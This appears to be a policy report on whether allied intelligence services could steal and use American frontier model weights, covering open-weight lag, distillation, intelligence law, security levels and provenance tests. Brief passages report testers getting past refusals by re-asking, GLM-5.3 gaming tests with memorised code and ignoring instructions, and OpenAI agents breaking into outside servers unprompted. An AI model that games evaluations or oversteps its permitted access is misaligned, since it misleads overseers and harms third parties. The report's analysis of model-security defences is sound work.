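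Serving a whole economy would take far more processors than serving an intelligence agency. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy on 24 processors generates 5,000 tokens a second across all users, or 432 million a day. An agency with 5,000 analysts could give each of them 86,400 tokens a day, which is more than most people could read. Now suppose that 20 million workers each use 200,000 tokens a day because AI agents do part of their jobs. The country would need 4 trillion tokens a day, which would take about 9,300 copies on some 220,000 processors. That is more than two of the EU's planned gigafactories would hold, even before allowing for peak demand.

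America's allies have little computing power to spare for using stolen weights. Dada puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at more than 75 per cent and Europe's at 5 per cent. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, all the countries outside the United States and China have about a tenth between them.

An ally also could not use all of its share of computing power for a stolen model. American companies operate many of the data centres in allied countries, and no intelligence service would put stolen American weights on an American company's machines. It would need computers fully controlled by its own government or by a company that government trusted.

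### The lead over open-weight models

Besides a subscription, the obvious alternative to stealing a model is to download an open-weight one, which already has several of the advantages that make theft attractive. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that users can run such a model privately and adapt it, and that the supplier can never change or withdraw it. The safeguards are not much of an obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers asked again.

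For an intelligence service, a stolen model is worth having only if it is better than the free ones. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models with an index that combines many tests. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The error margins on those two scores overlap, so any one comparison is rough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the group's findings, shows an average lag of about three months in October 2025. These averages show no sign that open-weight models are steadily catching up.

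AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the longer attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it, but the institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. Most of the open-weight models it tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

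More recent measurements do not continue the trend. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
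|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, from January 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Index of cyber tests, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Earlier frontier scores, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

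The last two rows matter for an allied service that does not want to run a Chinese model on secret material. If it insists on an American model, its free alternative lags by almost six months rather than three. Even so, 177 days before Raschka's post was 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. If that was the model he compared Ergo with, by December anyone could download a rough equivalent of the model that Washington had barred foreigners from using in June.

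The lags may also make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. Their developers can train them, deliberately or not, on material that appears in the tests. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, examined GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code played a part in about 80 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen the same in closed models, so memorisation helps them too.

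A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American counterpart of the British institute, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking on its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. When the two institutes tested Kimi K3, it completed their 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

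### How a stolen model ages

A thief gets less than four months of use from a four-month lag, because the lag starts when the closed model is released. If the service needs six weeks after the release to copy the file and get it running, it has about two and a half months before the free models are as good. If the theft takes four months, the service could have waited and downloaded an equally good model for free.

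A stolen model will work as well as it did on the first day for as long as the ally has processors to run it. Meanwhile, the free alternative improves, so its value (A) rises towards the stolen model's value (V) until there is no difference left. The difference disappears sooner for an ally that can also rent the newest closed models, because once the developer releases a better version, a subscription is better than the stolen copy for any work the ally can send to an American company.

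Stealing a model before its release would give the ally a longer advantage. Developers use their models internally before selling them, and some models never go on general sale. If free models caught up four months after a model's release, a service that stole it two months before release and ran it immediately would have a six-month advantage over them. The service would also have the model before the developer's customers did. But fewer people know about internal models and fewer machines hold them, so the chance of success (p) would probably be lower.

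Some models are also much further ahead than the average lag suggests. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. A thief would have gained much more from stealing that model than from stealing an ordinary upgrade. In July AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

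On at least one test, an open-weight model soon came close to matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, released in August, and its own Mythos Preview on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and was arguing that the model was dangerous, so it had a reason to stress how close the two were. But the figures also make Anthropic's own model look less special, which makes them somewhat more believable.

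### Distillation and mixed models as substitutes

Allied companies could narrow the gap themselves by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI estimates, on thin evidence, that this can make a developer's computing power several times more effective. That is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage, but it helps more than copying methods does.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition exam. The smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation doesn't require an enormous amount of text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have extracted some 100 billion from Claude. But to make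 a model reason well across many kinds of problem, a developer probably also has to train it by trial and error, which takes equipment and expertise that outputs don't provide.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy. They said the companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers so that no single developer would notice the pattern. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* adds that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

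The agencies alleged that Moonshot AI had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. They may well be right about the other 17, but because of the June ban, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used it for some late improvements, but hardly for much more.

If Chinese developers are distilling American closed models, the open-weight models that allies could fall back on owe part of their quality to those closed models. The advisory recommends that American developers detect distillation, change their responses to suspected distillers, and share information with each other. If those measures work, Chinese open-weight models will fall further behind, and stolen weights would be worth more to allies because their free alternative would be worse. It is hard to say how much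 more, because Chinese developers also have good researchers and methods of their own.

For an ally, distillation is also an awkward substitute for stolen weights. A company that distills a model usually breaks the American developer's terms of use, and the advisory calls for allied nations to share information to help stop the practice. A government could hardly help while backing a company that did it. More importantly, a company can only distill a model it can use, so it could copy some of Fable 5's abilities but not those of Mythos 5.1, which it cannot query.

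Sakana AI built Fugu Ultra, which Axios calls an orchestrator, without training a frontier model. An orchestrator can give each part of a task to the model that is best at it and have another model check the result. Because different models make different mistakes, the combination may well outperform any one of them.

Fugu Ultra would not suit an intelligence service, though, because every question it passes to an American model goes to an American company. The service could run a similar program on its own machines using only open-weight models, but those models are several months behind.

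### Uses for a lead of a few months

For commercial work, a lead of a few months is worth very little, so V − A is close to zero. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A company in an allied country can therefore download most of what it needs and rent the rest. A stolen model would give it a small, temporary improvement that it would have to keep secret.

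The same goes for most government work, including much of what intelligence services do. A service that wants to translate intercepted calls or summarise a million captured documents needs privacy more than it needs the best model, and an open-weight model provides that. A better model would make fewer mistakes in the summaries, but the service would get that improvement for free a few months later.

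Finding software flaws is different, because the flaws can stay useful after the stolen model loses its lead. Suppose that a stolen model finds ten usable flaws a month and the best open-weight model finds four. Over a four-month lead, the service gains 24 extra flaws. If each remains unfixed for a year, five-sixths of the time the service can use them comes after open-weight models have caught up. If the service uses one of those flaws to get into a foreign ministry's network, it might keep that access even after the flaw is fixed.

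These numbers are invented, and the important one is how long a flaw survives. Defenders with the same model will look for the same flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported signs that AI was already finding vulnerabilities at scale, and a spike in disclosures after Mythos. If software makers fix each flaw after two months, the same 24 flaws give the service 48 flaw-months, a sixth of the earlier figure. A thief would therefore gain most from a model that its developer had not yet given to defenders. Anthropic's and Google's programmes for selected defenders are designed to keep that period short.

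Finding the flaws also takes many more processors than the minimum. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated network attack. The illustrative copy above, on 24 processors, could make only about four such attempts a day if it had to generate every token, though much of the total would be text the model reads, which is faster than generating it. Fifty copies on 1,200 processors could make more than 200 attempts a day. Allied governments can run that many too, but doing so takes more than a few servers.

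Free models already do some of this work well. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. A service whose targets are slow to update does not need a stolen model. A stolen model's extra ability would matter mainly against well-defended targets, where the service needs flaws that nobody else knows about.

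An open-weight model's reliability may matter as much as its skill. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had forbidden it to, Help Net Security reported. A service running a secret operation would worry about a model that ignores instructions, since one unauthorised step could expose the operation. A stolen American model would not necessarily solve this problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government server without anyone telling them to.

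Breaking encryption might be the most valuable use. A signals-intelligence agency stores messages it cannot yet read. If it had a model that could find weaknesses in the encryption, it could read years of stored messages, and switching to new encryption now would not protect them. This remains speculative, and once a developer had found such a weakness, an allied service could learn about it without having the model.

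## Which allied services have the mandate and the means

A lead of a few months is most useful to a service that already breaks into well-defended foreign networks. Only some allies have such a service, and their laws differ on what it may collect and for whom. An ally's law can't make theft legal in California, but it does determine what the ally's ministers may approve and what its officers can refuse to do. A permissive law is weak evidence that a service would target a developer, while a ban is somewhat stronger evidence that it would not, because officers who break the ban risk punishment at home as well as abroad.

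### What each law lets a service collect

French law has the most permissive wording. The intelligence law of July 2015 (Journal officiel de la République française, 2015) lets French services use special collection techniques for the "defence and promotion" of the nation's fundamental interests. It lists independence and national defence first, foreign policy second, and France's "major economic, industrial and scientific interests" third, ahead of the prevention of terrorism. The *Code de la sécurité intérieure*, the internal security code, has the same list.

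The word "promotion" covers gaining advantages as well as avoiding losses. A French minister could reasonably call a frontier model an economic, industrial and scientific interest. The 2015 law also exempted designated intelligence officers from France's computer-crime offences when acting abroad to protect the listed interests.

Article 17 of a 2026 French defence bill would amend the same code to require current and former officers of the main services to notify the government before publishing anything about their service's work (Thillaye, 2026, *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*). This would not change the list of purposes. But it might make admissions by former officers rarer, and outsiders know about French industrial espionage partly because a former chief of the foreign service talked about it.

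Britain's Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows MI6, the foreign intelligence service, to act in the interests of national security or the country's "economic well-being", or to help fight serious crime. GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, may act for similar purposes. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is stricter about interception and hacking. It allows a warrant on economic grounds only where the economic interests at stake are also relevant to national security.

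That condition would do little to stop an operation against an AI developer, because after the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 a British official could easily make the national-security case. The economic ground also covers only information about people outside the British Islands. This limit would protect Google DeepMind's staff in London better than OpenAI's in San Francisco, but it does not apply to a warrant issued on national-security grounds alone.

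Germany has the clearest ban on economic espionage. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, used to intercept foreigners' communications abroad under a general description of its task. In June 2016 the federal government proposed specific rules for this interception (Bundesregierung, 2016). The resulting law forbade intercepting these communications to gain competitive advantages, under the label of economic espionage. Parliament kept the ban when it rewrote the rules in 2021. As first written, the ban covered only interception, not recruiting agents.

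A much larger reform would make AI an express subject of German intelligence. The cabinet passed the package on 12 August 2026, according to a law firm's note, Freshfields' *Data on demand* (2026). DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) reported critics' warnings that it crossed red lines. Schantz (2026), a lawyer and former senior ministry official, examined the 707-page ministry draft in July for a civil-liberties group, in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*. The draft lists serious harm to the economy, to science or to the supply of critical technologies among the signs of a significant threat. It gives AI as an example of a "disruptive technology", and its explanatory notes cite AI again as a possible danger to Germany's economic structure. Schantz thinks these categories are so broad that the BND would become responsible for almost any serious threat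 with a foreign connection.

Under such a law, the BND could easily justify an interest in what an American developer was about to release. The ban on economic espionage probably survives, though. Schantz's summary has 14 points, mostly objections, but he doesn't mention the ban's removal, a change that a critic of wider powers would surely have noticed.

The draft would also let the BND secretly enter the systems of telecommunications providers in Germany, a power that Schantz considers doubtful from the outset. heise online's *BND should be allowed to hack IT giants and monitor internet nodes* described the proposals more bluntly. Services generally want such powers to read customers' messages rather than to take the provider's own secrets. But Google both runs a very large email service and builds frontier models, so the distinction could be weaker in its case.

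South Korea's National Intelligence Service Act, as revised in December 2020, lets the service collect information on foreign countries without specifying economic aims. The act treats industrial secrets as something to protect from foreign spies. Israel's Mossad has long worked without a statute of its own, so it has no public list of purposes to compare with the French one.

### Collecting for the state and supplying companies

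In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, including those of France, Germany, Britain, Japan and South Korea, agreed that no country should steal trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. This was a political promise rather than a treaty. It does not cover a service that copies a model for its own use or reads a developer's plans to brief ministers, because neither is meant to help a company compete. The German ban does not cover these cases either, because it too depends on the purpose of the collection.

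Stealing AI technology for a state-funded laboratory could serve either a state purpose or a commercial one. The theft serves the state if the laboratory belongs to the defence ministry and uses a stolen model to test the government's networks. If the laboratory hands stolen training methods to a national champion, the purpose is commercial, regardless of public ownership. Groupe Bull, for example, belonged to the French state when French intelligence helped it, but it competed with IBM for customers.

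A public laboratory is harder to classify if it learns from a stolen model, builds its own for the armed forces, and then publishes the weights for every company in the country to use. A government lawyer could defend the whole project as national security and would probably win in domestic courts, which are reluctant to second-guess a government about its security needs. The American developer would see the laboratory as a subsidised competitor selling stolen research to the developer's own customers.

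Even a clear ban needs someone to enforce it. Schantz complains that Germany's Independent Control Council, which oversees the BND, can review only how the agency handles personal data, not whether its actions are legal in general. An engineer's emails are personal data but a file of model weights probably is not, so the council might be able to examine how the BND read the emails but not how it copied the model.

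### What a theft would demand

RAND's scale of operational capacity rates operations, not countries. The same agency can run routine operations and also spend years on a single target if its government cares enough. RAND pairs each step of the scale with a security level (SL), which a system reaches when it can probably stop operations of that capacity.

| Capacity | Typical operation | Level needed to stop most of them |
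|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, or experienced hackers trying targets at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | A leading intelligence agency's standard operation | SL4 |
| OC5 | A top priority of one of the most capable states | SL5 |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They could also use state infrastructure and the access their government had built up over decades. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

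A full OC5 operation would cost about one billion dollars, roughly what the BND or France's DGSE spent in a year in the mid-2020s. Even spread over four years, it would take about a quarter of either agency's annual budget, and the government would have to justify using that money to target an American company instead of Russia. But the actual cost might be much lower. RAND points out that states reuse the tools they build, so one more attack costs far less than developing everything from scratch. An ally that had spent twenty years getting into Russian networks would already have much of what it needed.

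### Which allies rank near the top

Public rankings of cyber power consistently place Britain high but differ on most other allies. *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research institute, assessed 15 countries and placed only the United States in the first of three tiers. Britain, France, Israel, Canada and Australia were in the second, along with China and Russia. Japan was in the third, and the study did not cover Germany. The *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ranked Britain fourth, Australia fifth, the Netherlands sixth, South Korea seventh and France ninth.

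These rankings deserve limited trust. Germany, Canada and Japan all dropped out of Belfer's top ten between 2020 and 2022, and their services cannot have declined that much in two years. Israel missed the top ten both times, though hardly any specialist would rate its hackers below those of Vietnam, which came eighth in 2022. The index relies on public information and also counts capabilities such as defence and regulation, which don't help anyone break into OpenAI. It seems safe to put Britain near the top, and France and Israel probably belong there too. Neither study establishes that any ally could carry out an OC5 operation against a frontier developer.

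A service also can't necessarily do to an American company everything it can do elsewhere. Britain works so closely with the NSA that the people investigating a break-in would recognize some of its tools and methods. France has shared less of its capability.

The German chancellery wants the BND to rely less on findings from partners such as the NSA, heise online reports. Thorsten Wetzling, a researcher at the German think tank interface, said that in 2020 the BND was already collecting 1.2 trillion internet transactions a day at an exchange in Frankfurt. But an agency that can intercept that much traffic may still be unable to get into a guarded server. Another clause in the July draft would help more with breaking in. According to Schantz, it would oblige Germany's cyber security agency to pass software flaws on to the BND, including flaws with no fix yet.

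Of the allies whose law is public, France best combines a mandate to collect economic intelligence with the ability to act without American help. Britain is probably better equipped but more closely tied to the country it would be targeting. Israel may be as skilled as either, and less written law restrains it. Canada and Australia have capable agencies, but like Britain they belong to the Five Eyes. For most other allies, trying to steal a frontier developer's model weights would be unusually ambitious.

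### Whom the developers say they can stop

Developers generally describe the attackers they plan for by ability, not nationality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made no public commitment.

Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually specific about which attackers it covered. From May of that year, the company applied a standard called ASL-3 to its most capable model. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most of the company's own employees, but it excluded insiders working for a state and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The policy did not name any countries, so it excluded a French operation of this kind as much as a Chinese one.

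Google DeepMind sets its security targets according to what a model can do. The targets, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), follow the goals of RAND's security levels but not RAND's detailed measures. The target is SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research. For a model that could automate the research, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 but emphasises that the whole field must take this on. The target is only SL2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, even though the company concedes that such a model "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors".

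An allied service has most reason to steal that kind of model, and SL2 is meant to stop professional opportunists. Google's real defences may be stronger than the SL2 target suggests, because the company has dealt with state hackers since at least 2010, but it has not promised that it could stop a determined intelligence agency.

The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026 is consistent with these modest promises. By RAND's definitions, SL3 does not reliably stop a standard operation by a leading agency. Several allied services might therefore have a reasonable chance of success (p) without making AI a top national priority, which is less reassuring than the billion-dollar figure suggests. However, some of the experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder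 an OC5 operation.

Developers may become much harder to steal from. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues lead a task force that wants it to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the task force's draft standard, which would keep the weights on a network with no outside connections, inside a more tightly guarded zone, and physically limit how fast data could leave that zone.

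A speed limit can defeat a theft even if everything else fails. Suppose the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, like Kimi K3's, and the zone lets out one megabit per second. Copying them would take

**2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁶ bits per second ≈ 22.4 million seconds, or 259 days**

Frontier models lead open-weight models by about four months on average, so a transfer speed limit that made copying take longer than that would leave the thief with an outdated model. At ten megabits per second, copying would take only 26 days, and the limit would offer little protection. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a limit strict enough to be useful would also cripple legitimate work.

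Competition gives companies a reason to put off such measures. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It predicts that self-regulation would leave AI security uneven. Of the four approaches it compares, it rates mandatory government standards as the best defence against states. Those standards would also cost developers the most, which may make a government worried about competition with China hesitate to impose them.

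### The human route

A service that cannot get into a developer's network may still be able to reach someone who works there. American developers employ many citizens of allied countries, some of whom will eventually go home to jobs in universities, ministries or national AI companies. A service might approach them while they still work for the developer or after they return. Allied governments have to rely more on persuasion, patriotism or money than China, whose National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support intelligence work. Many engineers would refuse an allied service's request.

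People can supply methods and plans much more easily than weights, especially if the developer follows RAND's SL3 recommendations. Under these, fewer employees can access the weights, and those employees must work through software that makes copying difficult.

A service also has more power at home than abroad. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign intelligence service trying to take model weights secretly, but RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose services have used state power for operations on their own soil. A developer's office or rented data centre in an allied capital may therefore be easier for the local service to reach than the developer's headquarters.

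Developers can vet their staff, but probably not as thoroughly as a government could. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of trust, with interviews and close monitoring for the people nearest the weights. They leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough against top-priority state operations, or whether developers would need the American government's help. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting among the areas where companies and government should work together.

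Government help might protect developers less against allies than against rivals. An investigator looking for ties to China will find nothing wrong with a French engineer whose former professor advises the defence ministry in Paris. Treating every foreigner as a risk would close that gap, but Washington has already found the drawbacks too great, since it soon relaxed the June 2026 directive for Anthropic's own foreign staff.

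## How likely a theft is to be exposed

A service that can get into a developer's systems still has to consider whether the theft will be exposed. The developer may discover it, investigators may trace it to the state responsible, or outsiders may recognise what was stolen when somebody uses it. Recognition can also come first, since a developer that spotted its own model in a foreign product would search its records for a break-in it had missed.

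### Discovery at the developer

A spy who copies a document leaves the original in place, so its owner would probably learn of the theft only if somebody caught the spy in the act or talked afterwards. The graduates whom the DGSE reportedly steered into American technology companies could read documents as part of their jobs, so copying one would not have looked unusual.

Copying a model's weights is more conspicuous because the file is enormous and, as RAND points out, most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights. People and programs therefore rarely read the whole file and send it elsewhere, and a defender can watch for any that do. However, the model is hard to isolate because customers expect it to be online all the time. The developer also copies the file whenever it sets up more servers, so its monitoring has to distinguish theft from routine copying.

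Developers say little about how well such monitoring works. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it said it had begun to place preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The Medicare incident is a reason for caution, because OpenAI had the records of its agent's break-in but took almost eight weeks to notice. The comparison is loose, since those records came from a test run and had nothing to do with the weights, but the incident shows that a company can hold evidence of an intrusion for some time before anyone looks at it.

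Size does much less to protect release plans and research methods, because a few pages of text look like ordinary email traffic and a conversation leaves no trace on a network. Theft of this kind of information is probably about as likely to be discovered now as it was in the 1980s.

### Tracing the theft to a state

When investigators catch a human spy, they have a person with a nationality, an employer and perhaps a diplomatic passport. After a network intrusion, they may have only programs and server addresses to compare with those of known groups. American companies and agencies have studied Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers for two decades, but they know less about French or Israeli ones. They also expect China to try to steal models. If an unfamiliar intruder broke into OpenAI, most people would therefore suspect China first.

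The hacking of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom shows how hard it can be for the public to learn that an ally was responsible. In 2013 Belgacom found sophisticated spying software on its network. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, then pointed to Britain's GCHQ, although Britain and Belgium were allies in NATO and the European Union. Belgacom had discovered the intrusion itself, but the public attribution depended on an unrelated leak.

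In the other case, Canada's signals-intelligence agency found a family of spying programs in 2009 and judged with moderate certainty that a French intelligence agency was behind them. One clue was a program's internal name, Babar, after the elephant in the French children's books. Most of the known targets were Iranian, but they included a French-language media organisation in Canada. The public learned of this only in 2014, again from Snowden's documents. A government can therefore know for years that an ally spied on it without the press finding out, and it can still retaliate.

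Investigators can also blame the wrong country. After malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, some early analyses pointed to North Korea or China. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. If Washington blamed China for an ally's theft, the ally would be safe for a while, but it would have to stand by while the United States retaliated against China. Later exposure would then be even more embarrassing.

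American intelligence can also discover a theft by listening to the people who ordered it. Snowden's documents described American spying on the European Union's offices, and American intelligence papers that appeared online in 2023 seemed to describe private discussions among South Korean officials about artillery shells. Engineers would have to run a stolen model, officials would have to pay for its computers, and ministers would be told what it had found. Any of them might discuss it where the NSA can listen. This risk is greater for France or Japan than for Britain, because the Five Eyes partners mostly refrain, by long custom, from spying on one another. But the NSA works closely with Britain, so it can recognise British tools more easily.

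An American agency that learned of a theft this way might not tell anyone, even the developer, because an accusation could reveal how it knew. The ally might notice only that its requests for restricted models kept failing.

### Recognising a stolen model in use

People can detect the theft of a machine's design by seeing the copy. Three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and Stalin kept them and ordered a copy. In August 1947, foreign guests at an air show near Moscow saw Soviet bombers that looked so much like the B-29 that their appearance was enough to show the Soviets had copied it.

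If a stolen model runs on a classified network, its developer cannot inspect the weights or question the model to compare it with the original. The model's results may still leave the network, as when a service uses a software flaw that the model found, but a flaw does not normally show who or what discovered it. American aircraft detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within days, which proved that the Soviet Union had a bomb, but it was decrypted Soviet messages that exposed Klaus Fuchs as a spy. A run of unusually good break-ins might likewise suggest that a service had a powerful model without showing whose it was, especially once open-weight models could do much the same work.

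The position changes if a company offers the model to customers, since the developer can then buy access and test it.

### What tests of origin compare

Researchers have developed two main kinds of test for whether one model descends from another. One compares the models' weights, which requires having both files. The other compares their answers, which requires only being able to query the suspect model.

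*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's weights can reveal its descent. Training starts from random numbers, and the hidden units in a layer, the small elements that do its calculations, could be in any order without changing the model's answers. If two companies start training separately, unit 17 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. The test pairs each unit with its closest match in the other model and checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both. If they are, one model probably descends from the other or both share an ancestor.

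Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the leaked Mistral model, descended from Meta's Llama 2. Their test counts a distilled model as independent because such a model does not start from the original's weights, so the test could help distinguish a stolen file from an imitation.

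Other tests of this kind vary widely in quality. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five on the same collection of models, setting each to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs as related. The weakest detected 37.4 per cent of the related pairs, and the best, their own, detected all of them. *SELF* (2025), which proposes another weight-based test, warns that existing ones often perform poorly on altered weights or produce many false positives.

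If a company only rents out the suspect model, a developer would have to test it by asking it questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model confidently gets wrong, regardless of the order of the options, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in the same way. A suspect that makes the same mistakes is probably related to the original. In one illustration, a related model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10.

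On 770 pairs from 56 public models, this test caught 87.8 per cent of related pairs with 1 per cent false positives. Four earlier tests caught between 7 and 19 per cent, though two of them had performed much better in their own papers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports high detection rates and almost no false positives across about 700 suspect models, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) claims more than 90 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall. The gap is partly because Zhang and colleagues often prompted the two models in a pair in different formats, which suits the older tests badly. When they used plain text throughout, the best rival test caught 81.6 per cent and their own caught 89.8 per cent. These error rates therefore depend heavily on test conditions.

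Even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent is too high for a blind search. Suppose a developer tests 500 models on the market and only one descends from its own. It can expect about five false alarms and has an 88 per cent chance of detecting the real descendant, so any single alarm has only about a 15 per cent chance of being right. The test is much more useful if the developer has another reason to suspect a particular company. A match also would not show how the company got the model, because Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as relatives.

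The researchers warn against using their result as the sole basis for an accusation. Their largest models had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the suspect model to defeat the test. A state would have more reason to tamper than most companies, so the published detection rates probably overstate how often the test would detect theft by a state.

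A third approach can sometimes work from text alone. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) relies on the fact that a model retains the later part of its training data slightly better than the earlier part. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so an unrelated model should show the same pattern only by chance. Queries to over 40 descendants of public models revealed the pattern in nearly all of them. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would produce a match this strong at most once in a hundred million tries. The developer needs its own record of the training order, which it would normally have.

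When only a model's text was available, one method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed a few hundred, but it required repeating the last part of the original training several times and was tested mainly on tiny models. Identifying models from their text might one day expose a stolen model that wrote propaganda posts, but outsiders can't use it on reports that only cleared analysts read.

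### Two disputes over published models

Outsiders have already used such comparisons to accuse developers of copying. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro MoE, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. The group claimed that Huawei had built the model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues measured how widely the weights varied in each layer's four attention matrices, which control how a model relates one word to another. They then compared across models how this spread changed from the first layer to the last. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen was 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

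This was suggestive, but the original paper compared only twelve models and gave no error rate. Some pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below 0.927. But in Zhang and Goldstein's later comparison, what appears to be the same method caught 99.2 per cent of related pairs with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The accusation therefore deserves more weight than the original paper alone could justify.

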